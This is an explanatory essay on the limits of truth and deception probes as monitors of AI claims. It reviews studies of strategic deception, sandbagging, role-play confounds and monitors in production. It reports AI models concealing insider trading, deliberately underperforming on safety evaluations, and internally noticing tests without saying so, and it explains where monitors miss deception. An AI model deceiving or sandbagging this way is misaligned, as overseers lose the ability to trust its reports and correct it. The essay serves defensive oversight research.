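Overseers often need to check claims such as "The company is solvent" or "This use is authorised". Each is true only if certain facts hold and a rule applies to them.

Suppose a company has buildings worth £10 million, debts of £8 million and only £200,000 in cash. It has to repay £1 million on Friday, and nobody will lend it the shortfall. The company passes a balance-sheet test of solvency because its assets exceed its debts, but it fails a cash-flow test because it can't pay what it owes on time. If a model says the company is solvent and the claim gets a low truth score, the model may have represented the buildings as overvalued or the cash-flow test as the one that applies. The reviewer needs either a surveyor to check the valuation or a lawyer to check which test applies, but the score doesn't show which.

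A high score can also hide mistakes that cancel out. Suppose only the balance-sheet test applies, but the model applies the cash-flow test and uses an incorrect cash figure of £2 million. Its conclusion that the company is solvent is correct, but similar errors about the facts and the rule could produce a false conclusion about the next company.

"This use is authorised" raises a similar problem for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Imagine that an agent has approval to use a customer database for testing until Friday. Its claim to be authorised is false if the approval has expired, and also if it is using the database for marketing. Suppose that the truth score adds 1 if the approval is current and subtracts 1 if it isn't, and adds or subtracts 3 depending on whether the approval covers the purpose:

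| | Purpose covered | Purpose not covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval current** | 4 | −2 |
| **Approval expired** | 2 | −4 |

The only true claim has the highest score, 4, so the AUROC is 1. But a threshold of 0 would also pass the claim that scores 2, so the monitor would miss every expired approval for the right purpose, even though it would catch every use for the wrong purpose. A threshold of 3 would work, but a developer would discover this only by testing each way the claim can be false.

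Authorisation also depends on who gives it. A manager can authorise a use by saying "Go ahead", but an intern can't. If staff routinely ignore expiry dates, a direction that tracks accepted practice could give a high score to a claim that the written policy makes false.

It would help if the model stated each part of the claim separately: the approval ends on Friday, today is Saturday, the approval covers testing, and this task is testing. A reviewer could then check each part against a calendar, a log or the approval. Scoring the parts separately doesn't remove the threshold problem, because the parts can be of different kinds, but a low score would at least point to one part of the claim.

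### Detectors tested on deception

Many probes proposed for oversight are designed to detect deception rather than false statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, instructed a model to be honest or dishonest while stating simple facts, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the training left out the last five tokens of each statement. Those tokens usually included the words that made the statement true or false, so the probe had to learn about the intention to deceive.

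The probe worked well on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. However, the probe sometimes flagged honest responses as deceptive, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested it on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. The average AUROC was only 0.689, with 0.984 on one collection and 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. A good result in one model may therefore not carry over to another.

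They then trained probes for particular types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The best single probe for general use averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, which inflates the figure. In a fairer test on new scenarios whose type was known in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. Probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest reached AUROCs of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten collections. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the deception, but the general probe missed much of it.

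The subject and form of the training facts accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in performance, compared with 70.6% for the wording of the instructions. This suggests that deception detectors may be less sensitive to subject matter than truth probes are. But all the training sets consisted of factual statements, so the kind of correctness could still matter.

### Detectors tested on role-play

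The stress test that von Klinski and colleagues published in September 2026 also included a role-play experiment, much larger than the three tests described earlier. The researchers had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with reality, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. Each model answered 1,486 yes–no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character.

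They first scored each response together with the prompt that had produced it. A probe can succeed at this just by recognizing the character's prompt, since every false response follows one. So they also put both responses to each question after the character's prompt and scored them again. The AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for five of the eight earlier probes, and for the researchers' own, were:

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both |
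|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Scenes with a reason to deceive or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Facts, plus answers that conflict with an instruction (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first probe in the table uses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. The third probe fell well below chance, probably because the false response is the expected one after the character's prompt and the true response breaks character. The probe trained on plain facts was stable in Llama, but that may have been luck, because it fell to 0.22 in Gemma 4 31B.

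An average can also hide poor scores for individual characters. In Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.90 across the 15 characters when both responses followed the character's prompt, but it scored 0.999 for an astrologer and only 0.69 for a wizard from *Harry Potter*. A fictional character had the lowest score in every model. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training on so much text about these fictional worlds leads models to entangle facts about them with facts about the real one. The kind of correctness matters here because "A winged horse is a living animal" is correct in the story but not outside it.

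The researchers computed AUROC separately for each character and averaged the results, so even the 0.98 average doesn't show that one threshold would work for all 15. They also tested only single exchanges, and they expect that more misleading features remain to be found.

### Broader training and separate calibration

Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe outperformed the one trained on plain facts mainly because its training data included answers that conflict with an instruction. Dropping chemical symbols, one of the three topics, changed the results on role-play by no more than 0.001. Adding subjects is therefore not enough, and training data also needs cases in which truth conflicts with what usually accompanies it, as Jayabahu's results on identical labels suggest. For rules, this could mean including uses that everyone tolerates but the policy forbids.

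Broader training wouldn't necessarily put every kind of statement on the same scale, but calibration can. In the earlier example, the midpoint between true and false is −0.5 for empirical statements and 2.5 for definitional ones. Subtracting each kind's own midpoint gives:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Empirical** | 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 |
| **Definitional** | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 |

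A threshold of 0 now works for both kinds, and the pooled AUROC is 1.

This requires labelled examples of each kind and a way of sorting new statements. If the sorter puts 10% of each kind in the wrong group, it will pass 10% of the false definitions, which is far better than passing all of them, but it will also flag 10% of the true empirical statements. That will produce many false alarms if nearly everything the model says is true.

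The sorter only has to group statements that need the same threshold, and those groups may not match the four kinds of correctness. Nobody has to settle philosophical disputes about whether "Water is H₂O" is definitional in order to build it.

Calibrating a threshold can't help when the scores of true and false statements overlap, as they do for multi-step sums, or when the probe ranks them in reverse. A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and the scores discussed earlier shifted over a conversation.

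Overseers can look for such failures by checking a random sample of the passing claims of each kind. If they reviewed only flagged claims, they would never see the false definitions that pass. If 5% of passing definitions are false, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one false definition, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

### Checks suited to each kind

The most reliable way to deal with a misleading score is to check important claims without using the model's activations at all. The right check depends on the kind of correctness:

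| Kind | Independent check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Measure it, or consult a record | The record may be out of date |
| Definitional | Look up the definition in force | The listener may use the word differently |
| Mathematical | Recalculate, or run a proof checker | The formal statement may not say what people think it says |
| Conventional | Consult the rulebook and whoever has authority over it | Practice may have moved away from the written rule |

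Asking a second language model is a weaker check, because it may have learned the same popular errors from the same texts.

Mathematics now has the strongest checks. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version of the proof passed proof checkers. With that check, overseers don't need a truth score from Claude's activations to judge the theorem.

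People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain type of space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, and Claude proved that the answer is no. Without the word "closed", the question would be easy and the answer would be yes. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of either statement, so checking that the statement matches the question depends on understanding the definitions.

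Many results still lack a formal proof. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, and about 45% came with computer-checkable proof code. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake proof checkers are good at catching.

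Claims about facts and rules can rarely be checked this completely. An auditor can confirm a bank balance but may have to estimate the value of a building, and a policy may leave unclear whether "testing" includes a trial with real customers. A truth score could help decide which of these claims to check first, provided that some claims with high scores are checked too.

### Monitors in use in late 2026

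Developers usually monitor an AI agent with another that reads its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Lindsey (2026) gives an example in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team at Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

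Anthropic already runs some monitors of this type in production. They use tools that translate activations into text, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

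A written description of a model's activation could preserve information that a single score loses. "The approval expired on Friday" would be much more useful to a reviewer than a score of −2. But training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being accurate, so the reviewer would still have to check the approval.
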